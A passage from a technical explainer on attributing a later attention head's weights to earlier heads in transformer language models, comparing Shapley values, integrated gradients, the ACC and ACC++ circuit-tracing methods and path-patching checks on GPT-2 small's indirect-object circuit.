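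According to *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), all paths give the same credits when the function is a constant plus a separate term for each player. Score differences and relative attention have this form on one side of the dot product, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both return the contributions we already had.

The methods also agree on the query-key table. If H and K both have strength $t$, the score is $0.5 + 0.5t + 3t^2$. H's rate is $0.5 + 3t$, which averages 2.0, and K's is $3t$, which averages 1.5. At the end of the path, the gradient is 3.5 for H and 3 for K, which is the same double count as in the query-side and key-side totals. Averaging over the path removes it. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) uses integrated gradients to approximate Shapley values with less computation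 and gives conditions under which the two are equal.

Because of the softmax, Shapley values and integrated gradients can divide the credit very differently. Suppose three source tokens, including the target, start with scores of zero. One head adds 4 to the target's score and another adds 12. Together, they raise the target's attention weight by 0.667.

| Method | Head that adds 4 | Head that adds 12 |
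|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.316 | 0.351 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.167 | 0.500 |

The Shapley values are almost equal because either head alone would raise the weight above 0.96. Integrated gradients keep the 1:3 ratio of the heads' contributions to the score, as they always do when heads change only the target's score. I expect most people to want Shapley values if they plan to remove whole heads, and integrated gradients if they want to know which head contributed more to the score.

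The axioms don't settle which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, using the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley method gives half to each variable, and they call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. They argue that the straight path is the only single path that treats symmetric variables alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* found that even stronger symmetry conditions do not single out the straight path, and adds the requirement that the path keep the same shape for all inputs and baselines. This condition is mild, but it applies only to single paths, so it gives no reason to reject an average over many paths.

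### What an absent head leaves behind

Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. For Shapley methods, they find that the most consequential choice is often the value function, which defines what it means for a player to be absent. To divide an attention weight with Shapley values, we have to decide which components count as players and what replaces an absent one.

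Franco and colleagues' path starts from uniform attention, so it scales down the embedding and the MLP layers along with the heads. We could instead keep those at full strength and start from the pattern they produce without the heads. In the example where two heads each add 6 to the target's score and the rival has a score of 8, suppose an MLP layer supplied the 8. If the MLP layer stays at full strength, the heads raise the target's weight from 0.0003 to 0.982 and get 0.491 each. If we start from uniform attention, the total change is only 0.482, and each head gets 0.723 while the MLP layer gets −0.964. Both accounts are correct, but only the first measures how much of the attention the heads are responsible for given everything else the model computed.

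There are three common replacements for an absent head's output:

- Zero: the head writes nothing, as in the plain split of the scores.
- The mean: the head writes its average output over a set of reference prompts, so it gets credit only for what is unusual on this prompt.
- Resampled outputs: the head writes what it wrote on a randomly chosen reference prompt, and we average the resulting attention weights over many draws.

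The choice between a zero baseline and a mean baseline can decide whether a head gets any credit. Suppose H writes the same vector on every prompt, while K's average output is zero. With a mean baseline, the score starts at 1.0 because the baseline already includes H's output. K gets 3 and H gets nothing, whereas the zero baseline gave them 1.5 and 2.0. The zero baseline suits questions about how the mechanism works, while mean or resampled outputs are better for explaining why the head attends to this token on this prompt but not on others.

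Resampling and using the mean also give different results, because the average of several softmax outputs is not the softmax of the average scores. If A added 3 to the target's score on half of the reference prompts and subtracted 3 on the other half, its mean contribution would be zero, and the starting weight would be 0.333. Resampling would produce weights of 0.909 and 0.024, for an average starting weight of 0.467. Acting alone on our prompt, A would therefore get 0.576 using the mean and 0.443 using resampling.

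On the query side, we can take the replacement output from almost any prompt, since we multiply it by the current prompt's keys. On the key side, each source token needs a counterpart in the reference prompt (for an indirect object, the other prompt's indirect object), so prompts built from one template are much easier to use.

We must also choose whether the values filled in for absent heads should depend on the present heads. Sarpong and Commey distinguish a marginal value function, which fills in absent features regardless of the present ones, from a conditional one, which averages over cases where the present features have their observed values. The two give the same result only when the features are independent. Earlier heads often aren't independent, so a conditional value function can credit a head that has no effect on the scores, because its output helps predict what another head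 wrote. For a causal question, we want the marginal version.

The marginal version creates combinations of outputs the model would never produce. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations could distort Shapley values for deep networks. The risk is smaller when we change only the direct contributions to one row of scores, because the unusual input goes only to a softmax, whose behavior we know exactly. But a coalition containing S-inhibition heads and no embedding is still hard to interpret, and the frozen normalization scale may be wrong for it. If we remove heads from the whole model instead, the later layers also receive inputs unlike anything in training, and backup heads may take over. MacLeod and colleagues cite the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, which seem to move names only when the main name movers don't.

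### Computing the credits

Exact enumeration requires the value of all $2^n$ coalitions. That is 8 for three heads, about a million for 20, and about $3 \times 10^{32}$ for the 108 heads before layer 9 of GPT-2 small. With more than about 20 players, we should sample orders at random. One order of 108 heads needs 108 evaluations beyond the empty coalition, so 1,000 orders need 108,000. If we have already saved the contributions to the scores, each evaluation is one softmax over one row, and all of them can be done in seconds on a short prompt. If each evaluation requires running the model, the same calculation takes far more compute.

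One head can't change an attention weight by more than 1 in either direction, so the standard error from sampling $m$ orders is at most $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.03 for 1,000 orders. It is usually far lower. For head A, whose effect is either 0.576 or 0.478, it is about 0.005 with 100 orders. Following every sampled order with its reverse also helps. Each pair of heads then appears in both orders, so its dividend is split equally and only interactions among three or more heads add noise.

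KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, samples coalitions instead of orders and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. Eggen and colleagues give the weight for a coalition of $k$ players out of $n$ as

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}.$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the regression to match the results for both. With these weights, the coefficients estimate Shapley values. The method resembles the earlier proposal to remove random sets of heads and regress the result on which heads were present.

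Integrated gradients take much less computation than Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for a whole network, and for one row of attention the 64 steps require 64 softmaxes. The difference matters for Franco and colleagues because they divide each component's output along the singular directions of the later head's QK matrix. With 118 earlier components and 64 directions, one side of a single token pair has 7,552 candidates.

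With integrated gradients, we can split a component like this and the pieces' credits will add up exactly to the component's credit, because credit is linear in the contribution. Shapley values, however, depend on how we group the players. Suppose three heads could each saturate the target's weight alone. Each gets a third of the credit, but if we combine two of them into one player, the remaining head gets half. Combining heads is often the only way to make exact enumeration possible, and the S-inhibition heads are a natural group. But we should choose the groups before seeing the results and report them with the credits.

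### Published methods that come close

No published work appears to compute Shapley values with earlier heads as the players and a later head's attention weight as the value. The integrated-gradients method of Franco and colleagues is the closest match because it attributes an attention weight to earlier components. However, they use the credits to rank candidates for removal and don't present them as final shares.

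Shapley values have been computed for heads, but for outcomes other than a later head's attention. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) gives each head in a multilingual model a gate that is either open or closed and uses performance on a task in one language as the outcome. The resulting values can identify heads that reduce performance in that language, but they don't measure how a head affects a later head's attention.

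*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) comes closer by treating the query, key and value inputs of a single head as the players. Each input takes its activations from either the original prompt or a contrasting one, which makes eight coalitions. The paper scores each coalition by how far the head's output points toward the right answer and away from the wrong one. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, the query input had the largest share for the name movers and the key input had the largest share for the S-inhibition heads. To credit an earlier component, the paper multiplies each input's Shapley value by the component's linear share of the signal in that input.

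This two-stage design avoids a game with a hundred players, but because the second stage is linear, the credits of earlier heads no longer reflect redundancy among them. Saurez and colleagues also leave out layer normalization and consider only the final token position. Ignoring the other positions is a large omission for key composition, where the earlier heads write at the source tokens. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) skips the Shapley stage. When its method traces credit back through all three inputs, it gives each a fixed weight of one-third, so the weights can't show that a particular head depends mostly on its query.

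Several papers with similar titles use attention weights to explain which input tokens influenced a model's output, rather than explaining the attention weights themselves. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, prove that attention weights can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case, but that attention flows, which come from running a maximum-flow algorithm on the graph of attention weights, are Shapley values at least within a layer.

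Eggen and colleagues build a value function for coalitions of tokens from attention weights and their gradients. In one version, a coalition's value is the sum of its tokens' entries, so the Shapley values are those same entries, up to scale. The same would happen if we computed Shapley values for the query-side contributions to a raw score. The calculation is only useful when the heads' effects on the chosen quantity aren't already additive.

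## Searching for the few contributions that cause the attention

A Shapley or integrated-gradients division gives every earlier head a share of the attention, even if most are tiny. Since 2024, Gabriel Franco and Mark Crovella of Boston University, with several coauthors, have instead looked for a small set of contributions whose removal would end the attention. The result is a list of components rather than a share for each one.

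Whole head outputs don't give a short list of contributors, because most earlier heads write something that a given later head can read. We should expect this from the dimensions alone. A head in GPT-2 small reads 64 of 768 dimensions on each side, and a vector in a random direction has on average a twelfth of its squared length, or about 29% of its length, in those 64. Franco and Crovella proposed finding which of the 64 dimensions the later head is using on the prompt and ignoring the rest.

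### The singular directions of a QK matrix

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For a QK matrix in GPT-2 small there are 64 of them:

$$W_Q W_K^{\top} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

The $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the destination token, the $v_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors for the source token, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. The score, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, becomes

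$$x_d^{\top} W_Q W_K^{\top} x_s = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_d)\,(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

Term $k$ is large only if the destination vector has a large component along $u_k$ and the source vector has one along $v_k$.

The ordinary dot product of query and key is also a sum of 64 terms, one for each entry. But those entries are arbitrary. We could mix the columns of $W_Q$ and undo the mixing in $W_K$, and every score would stay the same while the 64 terms changed. The SVD depends only on the product of the two matrices, so it doesn't have this problem. (Biases and rotary encoding need the adjustments described earlier, after which one SVD per head is enough.)

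Franco and Crovella's *sparse decomposition hypothesis* is that when a head's task is to detect a particular pair of low-dimensional features, and both are present, a distinct few of the 64 terms will be large. The evidence from GPT-2 small mostly supports this. They called a head "firing" when it put more than half of its attention on one source token, and examined which directions each head used when it fired on 256 IOI prompts. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, used mainly one direction. S-inhibition head 8.6 used about six, largely the same ones on every prompt. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, which makes sense because it must compare two tokens in every respect to tell whether they are identical. When these heads weren't firing, a different small set of directions accounted for their scores.

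The large terms don't simply belong to the largest singular values, so the sparsity comes from the token vectors as well as the matrix. The number of directions was similarly small when the researchers ran the model on the first 21 tokens of 256 ordinary texts, so the sparsity isn't limited to IOI prompts.

#### Separating signal from noise

To decide which terms count, Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. The remaining terms are the signal. Suppose a head had only six directions, with these terms:

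$$3.0,\quad 1.1,\quad 0.6,\quad 0.3,\quad -0.4,\quad -0.6.$$

The six terms sum to 4.0. The last four sum to −0.1, and adding the 1.1 to them would make their sum positive, so the last four are noise. The first two terms, which sum to 4.1, are the signal. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three.

The rule is simple, but it discards every negative term. Franco and Crovella noticed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does *not* attend to a token. They also thought the rule might keep too many positive terms.

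#### Do singular directions correspond to features?

Singular vectors may correspond to features to some extent, because among all rank-one matrices of a given size, the one built from two vectors gives that pair the highest score. If a head must attend whenever one feature is at the destination and another is at the source, training could therefore align a pair of singular vectors with those features.

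The argument is weaker when a head handles several features, because singular vectors must be perpendicular even when the features aren't. Suppose a head matches each of two destination features with its own source feature, and both matches are equally strong. The source features are perpendicular, but the destination features have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The singular directions on the destination side lie along the sum and the difference of the two destination features. If only the first matching pair is present, its score of 1 splits into 0.8 from one direction and 0.2 from the other, and both directions are shared with the second pair.

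Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, acknowledge that several studies had relied on this correspondence between singular vectors and features without sound justification. They trained a head in a toy model to attend when specific pairs of features were present, so that they could compare its singular vectors with known features. The same comparison can't be made in a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features.

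*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead finds the directions by comparing how queries and keys vary together in two sets of inputs that differ in only one factor. The difference between the two covariances isolates the subspace for that factor, which can have more than one dimension. This method is better suited than the SVD to a feature that spans several singular vectors, but someone must choose the factor in advance, whereas the SVD needs only the model's weights.

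### Tracing signals back to earlier heads

Once they had the signal directions $S$ for a firing head, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head had written along them. For an earlier head with output $o_d$ at the destination token, the contribution is

$$\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o_d,$$

with the sign of each $u_k$ chosen so that the whole destination vector has a positive component along it. The source side uses $v_k$ and the output at the source token. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two sides.

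This isn't a share of the score, because the formula leaves out how strongly the other token responds in each direction. Two earlier heads can have equal contributions even if one wrote along a direction where the key is strong and the other along one where it is weak. The query-side split described earlier would distinguish them.

Starting from the three name movers, the researchers kept the smallest set of earlier heads whose contributions made up at least 70% of the total, then repeated the process for any of those heads that were also firing. They ignored attention to the first token. After they kept only the most frequent connections, the trace contained 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads in the published IOI circuit that a trace from the name movers could reach, giving a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. The other 10 heads could be errors, or real participants that the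 earlier study missed.

To test the connections, the researchers subtracted an earlier head's signal and measured the model's preference for the correct name. The preference weakened for almost all the connections they tested, and it strengthened when they added a second copy of the signal. The edits were so tiny that the residual vectors before and after an edit at the later head's input generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999.

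For some connections into name mover 9.6, removing the signal at the head's input improved the model's performance on the task, even though it lowered the head's attention score as expected. The trace was correct about what guided the head's attention, but that attention didn't affect the answer in the way the head's role would suggest.

### ACC: the smallest subspace and the fewest components

The 2024 method depends on several rules of thumb, none of which defines a correct answer. In their NeurIPS 2025 paper, Franco and Crovella define one through what they call the *attention-causal communication* (ACC) problem. For a head that attends from one token to another, the problem is to find the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the attention wouldn't have happened if those components hadn't written into that subspace.

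This is hard to solve directly. There are infinitely many subspaces, and the softmax prevents us from adding up contributions to the weight. Franco and Crovella consider only subspaces spanned by singular directions, and they replace the weight with relative attention, the target's score minus the mean score of the other source tokens. The search then has two steps:

1. Split the relative attention among the singular directions and take the fewest directions whose terms sum to the total. These span the subspace.
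2. Split it again among the earlier components, counting only what each wrote into that subspace, and take the fewest components whose contributions sum to the total.

Because everything is linear, "the fewest" is easy to find in each step by taking the largest contributions first.

We have seen that a weight above $1/d$ always comes with positive relative attention. Removing enough contributions to bring the relative attention to zero therefore guarantees that the weight is at most $1/d$, so the head no longer attends preferentially to the token. This holds for direct contributions with the normalization scale frozen, as in the earlier splits.

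Franco and Crovella tested the method on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Besides IOI, they used two tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing a pronoun to match a name. The signal subspaces were consistently small. The traced circuits matched the first published circuit for each task about as well as circuits found with patching did. ACC needs one ordinary run of the model, whereas patching requires many runs and usually a second set of prompts. Adding or removing the signals also changed the models' performance.

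The attention-sink signals mentioned earlier came from the source tokens in the GPT-2 small examples on the IOI task and from the destination tokens in the Gemma-2 2B examples, so analyzing only one side would miss some of them.

#### Why relative attention makes the list too long

The guarantee holds in only one direction. A weight can fall below $1/d$ long before relative attention reaches zero, in which case ACC keeps removing components after the attention has ended.

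Take four source tokens with scores (7, 4, −4, −4), where the first is the target. Its weight is 0.953 and its relative attention is 8.33. Four components produced the scores:

| Component | Effect on the scores | Contribution to relative attention |
|---|---|---|
| P | adds 6 to the target | 6.00 |
| Q | adds 1 to the target | 1.00 |
| V | adds 4 to the second token | −1.33 |
| W | subtracts 4 from each of the last two tokens | 2.67 |

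Removing P alone lowers the target's weight to 0.047, far below 1/4. But the remaining relative attention is 2.33, so ACC also selects W, the next largest contribution, as a cause. Removing W as well only changes the weight from 0.047 to 0.046, because W suppressed two tokens that would have received little attention anyway.

### ACC++: search on the attention weight itself

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that replaces relative attention with the attention weight and uses the integrated-gradients calculation from the previous section. ACC++ also treats each component's output along each singular direction as a separate candidate, instead of looking for a single subspace shared by all the components. The search can therefore select a head's output along direction 5 without including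 the rest of that head's output or other heads' outputs along direction 5.

For one head and one token pair, the algorithm is:

1. Choose a side. On the query side, the candidates are the pieces $(u_k \cdot o_d^{(i)})\,u_k$ for every earlier component $i$ and direction $k$. On the key side, they are the corresponding pieces along $v_k$ at the source tokens.
2. Compute how much each candidate adds to the score of every source token. This gives a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each source token, and the rows sum to the head's actual scores.
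3. Use integrated gradients to give each row a credit for the target's attention weight.
4. Remove candidates in order of credit, highest first, and recompute the softmax after each removal.
5. Stop when the weight no longer exceeds a threshold, $\tau = k/d$. (This $k$ is a fixed number between 1.5 and 2.5, not the index of a direction.)

The removed candidates are the answer. No step requires running the model again, because each removal only subtracts a row from the scores.

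We search the query and key sides separately. A query-side removal changes only the destination vector, so every key stays the same. On the key side, we keep the query fixed and remove what a component wrote along one direction at *all* the source tokens. The key-side list therefore identifies a component and a direction, but not the source token where the component's output mattered. To find that token, we have to look along the candidate's row in the table.

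If each of the four components above is treated as a single candidate, ACC++ removes P and stops. In the constructed example with heads A, B and C, it removes only A. This lowers the target's weight from 0.947 to 0.468, which is below the threshold for both $k=1.5$ (0.5) and $k=2.5$ (0.833). ACC would list both A and B, because their contributions, 3 and 1, are both needed to reach the relative attention of 4.

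In this second case, ACC++ has the shorter list because its target is easier to reach. ACC removes components until the weight is certain to be no higher than $1/d$, while ACC++ stops at 1.5 to 2.5 times that value. If we set $k$ to 1, ACC++ would also remove B.

### How much smaller the traces are

To trace a circuit for a whole prompt, the researchers repeat the search for each selected component that is itself an attention head. A head can appear as several nodes, one for each token pair it attends between, and each edge is a selected signal. For IOI prompts, Franco and colleagues report these graph sizes:

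| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

They summarize the reduction as 2 to 10 times. That range fits the nodes, which fall by factors of 2.4 and 7.9, and the edges in GPT-2 small, which fall by a factor of 4.1. But the edges in Gemma-2 2B fall by a factor of 33, from 7,086 to 215, which is few enough for a person to read through in an afternoon.

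Most signals ACC++ selects use a single singular direction, while ACC's signals use more. But the two methods define a signal differently. ACC first chooses a subspace and then takes everything a component wrote into it, whereas ACC++ starts from candidates with one direction each and can select just one of them.

Precision, recall and F1 (which combines the two) against the published reference circuits stayed about the same, so the much smaller graphs didn't lose noticeably more of the known circuit. But this is weak evidence that the deleted nodes were mistakes. If most of them had been heads outside the reference circuit, precision should have risen. Many may have been repeat appearances of heads already in the graph. The reference circuits are also averages over many prompts, which makes them a questionable standard for a method whose main finding is that circuits differ from prompt to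 prompt.

### What the list leaves out

#### A shorter list may exist

ACC++ is meant to find a *small* set, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest one. It computes the credits once, at the start, although each removal changes the effect of the remaining candidates. It also never tries combinations out of order.

Suppose a head has ten source tokens. Candidates X and Z each add 2.5 to the target's score. Another component adds 8 to a rival's score, and candidate Y cancels this by subtracting 8. The resulting scores are 5 for the target and 0 for the rest, which gives the target a weight of 0.943. The credits are 0.42 each for X and Z and 0.15 for Y. With $k=2.5$, the threshold is 0.25:

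| Removed | Target's weight | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.575 | No |
| X and Z | 0.100 | Yes |
| Y | 0.047 | Yes |

ACC++ returns X and Z. Removing Y alone would also end the attention, and more completely, but Y isn't on the list. Recomputing the credits after the first removal doesn't help, since Z would still rank above Y. Integrated gradients give Y little credit because the rival's score is zero along the whole path, so the path doesn't show how high that score would be without Y.

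A component's absence from the list is therefore not evidence that it is unimportant. Here the attention depends on Y, but we would find that out only by removing Y separately. Testing each candidate this way takes one softmax per candidate for a single row of scores, and I think it's worth doing whenever we use the list to claim that some head doesn't matter.

#### Redundant heads appear, but partners may not

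The search handles redundancy well. In the earlier example with redundant heads M and N, ACC++ removes one head and, because the weight is still above the threshold, removes the other too, so both end up on the list.

The search is less reliable when the attention requires several heads together. In the example where two heads each add 6 to the target's score against a rival at 8, removing one head lowers the weight from 0.982 to 0.119. This is below the threshold, which is 0.75 for $k=1.5$ and two source tokens, so the search stops. It lists only one of the two heads, chosen by the tie-breaking rule, although both contribute equally. In a real model, their contributions would differ slightly, and the listed head could change from one prompt to the next without any real change in the mechanism.

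Some of the differences that Franco and colleagues find between circuits for different prompts might therefore reflect near-ties. Near-ties probably can't explain the clean split between the two name orders in GPT-2 small, because a random choice between equivalent heads would not produce it.

#### The threshold depends on the length of the prompt

The range for $k$ is where Franco and colleagues found that unusually concentrated attention begins. They used 2.5 for IOI and 1.5 for a multilingual version of the task, and they describe the rule as a heuristic. Lower values of $k$ produce larger graphs.

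Dividing by $d$ makes the amount that must be removed depend on the number of source tokens. Consider a target with a weight of 0.5, and $k=2.5$. With 15 source tokens, which is typical of an IOI prompt, the threshold is 0.167, and the target's log-odds must fall by 1.6. With 1,000 source tokens, the threshold is 0.0025, and the log-odds must fall by 6.0. The same head with the same weight on its target could therefore need a much longer list in the longer text. With only one or two source tokens, the threshold exceeds 1, so no weight is high enough to need explaining.

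The published tests used short prompts, so they don't show how the rule behaves on documents of thousands of tokens. A fixed target, such as halving the weight, would make results easier to compare between texts, but it wouldn't be related to uniform attention in the same way.

#### The trace stops at MLP layers

The list can include an MLP layer, but ACC++ doesn't trace what caused the MLP to write the selected signal, because the search explains attention patterns, which MLPs don't have.

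This matters for heads like 10.7, whose keys depend heavily on the first MLP layer. The search could identify this layer as the source of the matching signal at "Mary", but not which parts of the MLP's input produced it. That matters little for the first layer, since most of the information comes from the token itself, but an MLP in the middle of the network can combine the outputs of dozens of heads. An earlier head that acts entirely through such an MLP will be missing from the graph.

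### Do the signals matter, and what do they mean?

Removing the listed contributions could eliminate the attention in the softmax calculation without affecting the model's output. Franco and colleagues therefore removed and strengthened the ACC++ signals in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B and measured performance on the IOI task. These edits affected performance substantially, and much more than the same edits to randomly chosen signals. The residual vectors kept nearly the same direction and length, so the effects didn't come from pushing the models into a highly unusual state.

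The researchers also tried to find out what each signal represents. Attention depends on a match, so they first paired each signal with the direction on the other side that it matches most strongly. For a signal along a single $u_k$, the partner is $v_k$. They then searched 10,000 texts for the token pairs that matched most strongly along those two directions. One language model read the top 40 examples and wrote a short description. Another judged whether the description fitted each of 20 top examples and 20 random ones, without being told which were which.

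A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the top examples than for the random ones, after a correction for testing thousands of signals. In the three models, 63%, 50% and 31% of signals passed. The test covered between 13,406 and 22,223 signals per model.

A signal can count as "interpretable" even if its description misses most of what the signal responds to. The correction allows a false discovery rate of 5% within each layer. In a layer where half the signals pass, a signal would qualify if the judge accepted its description for only 5 of the 20 top examples and none of the random ones (the one-sided probability of this by chance is 0.024). Franco and colleagues say that the criterion separates signal from noise but doesn't fully measure the quality of a description.

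The percentages also don't cover the description of the signal on "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. For the few circuits they examined by hand, the researchers used a stronger language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and did not run the full scoring procedure. Their printed examples of this signal are mostly program code and mathematical notation, such as the second of two numbered arrays or the *y* that follows an *x*. The description therefore comes from text very unlike the prompt it is supposed to explain, though GPT-2 small could plausibly use the same signal for the second of two names.

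## Checking an attribution by intervention

The attributions so far come from arithmetic on activations saved during one run of the model. To check one, we can change what an earlier head contributes and see whether the later head's attention changes as predicted. Ordinary ablation removes or replaces a head's output everywhere, which can affect every later component. Path patching replaces it only in the input to a chosen later component.

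### Predict, patch and recompute

To test the influence of one earlier head on one later head:

1. Predict the new attention weights. Subtract the earlier head's contributions from the later head's scores and apply the softmax.
2. Run the model on the prompt up to the later head.
3. Remove or replace the earlier head's output in the residual vectors that form the later head's query, its keys, or both. Leave its values and all other heads' inputs alone.
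4. Recompute the scores and the softmax.
5. Compare the whole row of weights with the prediction.

In the constructed example with heads A, B and C, the predicted attention weights after removing A are 0.468 on the target, 0.063 on the rival and 0.468 on the third token.

If we replace the earlier head's output with zero, freeze the normalization scale and change only the direct path, the result has to match the attribution, because the test repeats the algebra that produced it. A mismatch means there is a bug, such as a missing bias. We learn something about the model only when we relax one of these conditions.

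The prediction should come from the contributions to the scores, not from the final credits. Removing A lowers the target's weight by 0.478, but A's Shapley value is 0.527 and its integrated-gradients credit is 0.504. These differences don't show that either credit is wrong, because both average over situations in which other heads are partly or wholly absent.

In many models, several heads share one set of keys, so editing the keys changes all of those heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, avoids this by recomputing one head's attention scores with the replacement keys, leaving its values and the other heads unchanged. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) instead replaces keys and values together for chosen destination tokens. This tests whether a route carries information, but it can't separate a change in where the head attends from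 a change in what it copies.

### Query only, key only and both

An earlier head may write at the destination token and at the source tokens, so we should run the test three times. Suppose head J does this, and a later head chooses between a target and one rival. The difference between their scores is 4, made up as follows:

| | Rest of the keys | J's part of the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the query | 0.5 | 0.5 |
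| J's part of the query | 1 | 2 |

The three interventions give:

| J removed from | Score difference | Drop | Target's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | – | 0.982 |
| Query only | 1 | 3 | 0.731 |
| Keys only | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.818 |
| Both | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.622 |

The separate drops sum to 5.5, but the joint drop is 3.5. The excess of 2 comes from the match between J's two pieces, which both separate drops include. If the sum had equaled the joint drop, the two pieces would not have interacted, and if it had been lower, their match would have lowered the score difference.

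We should make this comparison in score differences or pairwise log-odds, because the softmax distorts interactions. In attention weights, the separate drops sum to 0.415, only 0.055 more than the joint drop of 0.360. The same three runs work for two different heads, one writing into the query and the other into the keys.

### What each choice tests

#### The replacement

Replacing a head's output with zero (zero ablation) tests the plain split of the scores, which counts everything the head wrote. Replacing it with its mean tests an attribution that uses a mean baseline, and resampling it tests one that averages over reference prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on the IOI task, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a kind of bias.

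The choice of reference prompts matters as much as the choice of method. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. They also averaged within each sentence template, so the replacement kept the grammatical information for each position.

Mean and resampled replacement can give similar answers. *Successor Heads* (2023) studies heads that advance a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday". It estimates that this behavior accounts for 27% of a head's total effect with mean ablation and 30% with resampling. Those figures concern the model's output, so the two methods may not agree as closely on attention.

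The direction of a replacement can matter too. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by a passage arguing for a wrong answer. The control prompts used the same passage but replaced the wrong answer's name with a phrase such as "a person". In Gemma-3 12B, replacing the outputs of eight earlier heads in the persuasive prompt with those from the control prompt raised the probability of the right answer by 60.37 percentage points. The reverse replacement, in the control prompt, lowered it by only 11.61 points.

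#### The source positions

Removing an earlier head's output at the target token alone tests its contribution to that token's score, while removing it at every source token tests its effect on the differences between scores. If the earlier head adds 3 to the scores of both the target and another source token, the first test lowers the target's score relative to the other's by 3, and the second leaves the difference unchanged. We need the second test to support a claim about why the later head attends more to one token than another. This test also matches the key-side search in ACC++.

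#### The path

To test a direct attribution, we change only the direct path from the earlier head to the later one. If we also recompute the components in between, we measure the total effect on the later head, which the plain split of the scores doesn't predict. Path patching in the IOI study recomputed the MLP layers but held the other heads fixed, so it counts an effect that passes through an MLP as direct. A split of the scores would assign that effect to the MLP.

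#### The prompts

Intervening on one prompt tests an attribution only for that prompt. A claim about a head's usual role, including one based on a fitted logistic model, needs to be tested on many prompts. The average result may combine two mechanisms, so the individual results are worth keeping.

If we choose heads because their effects look large, we should measure those effects again on new prompts. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* tests each of 1,152 heads on one set of prompt pairs, then tests the highest-ranked heads together on a second set, in groups of increasing size. It tests the final selection once on a third set.

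| Choice | Attribution it tests |
|---|---|
| Zero, direct path, one prompt | Plain split of the scores |
| Mean or resampled, direct path | Attribution with the same baseline |
| One source position | Key-side contribution to one score |
| All source positions | Effect on the preference among tokens |
| Intermediate components recomputed | Total effect, including indirect routes |
| Many prompts | A head's usual role |

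### The S-inhibition heads and the name movers' queries

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find which earlier heads guide the name movers' attention. For each IOI prompt, they made a second prompt with three random names and took four steps:

1. They ran the model on both prompts and saved the activations.
2. They ran the IOI prompt again with one earlier head's output taken from the random-name prompt. All other heads kept their original outputs, while the MLP layers and normalization responded to the change.
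3. They saved the queries that the name movers would have formed in this run.
4. They ran the IOI prompt once more with only those queries replaced, and let everything after them respond.

The researchers measured the effect on the logit difference between the two names, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Patching the four S-inhibition heads significantly reduced this difference. When the researchers patched all four into the queries together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is good evidence for the query route, since no other input to the name movers changed directly. But they ranked the individual heads by their effect on the model's output, so the ranking doesn't divide the attention weight among the four.

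In a second experiment, they replaced the four heads' complete outputs with outputs from prompts that altered the subject's name, its position, or both. The logit differences were:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A positive logit difference favors "Mary". When both signals were inverted, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it. If each signal counts as 1 when original and −1 when inverted, and the random name counts as 0, an additive formula of 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal fits these results with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John", because taking the outputs from prompts with longer openings barely changed the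 logit difference, which was 3.57 instead of 3.56.

Later work supports the main finding. Makelov and colleagues found the same two kinds of information when they split the query of name mover 10.0, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also describes the signal as mostly positional. That paper also warns that patching a chosen subspace instead of a whole output can produce an illusory result on this task. Franco and colleagues' trace of head 9.9 suggests that the original account of the name movers' keys still needs revising.

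### Head 4.11 and the previous position

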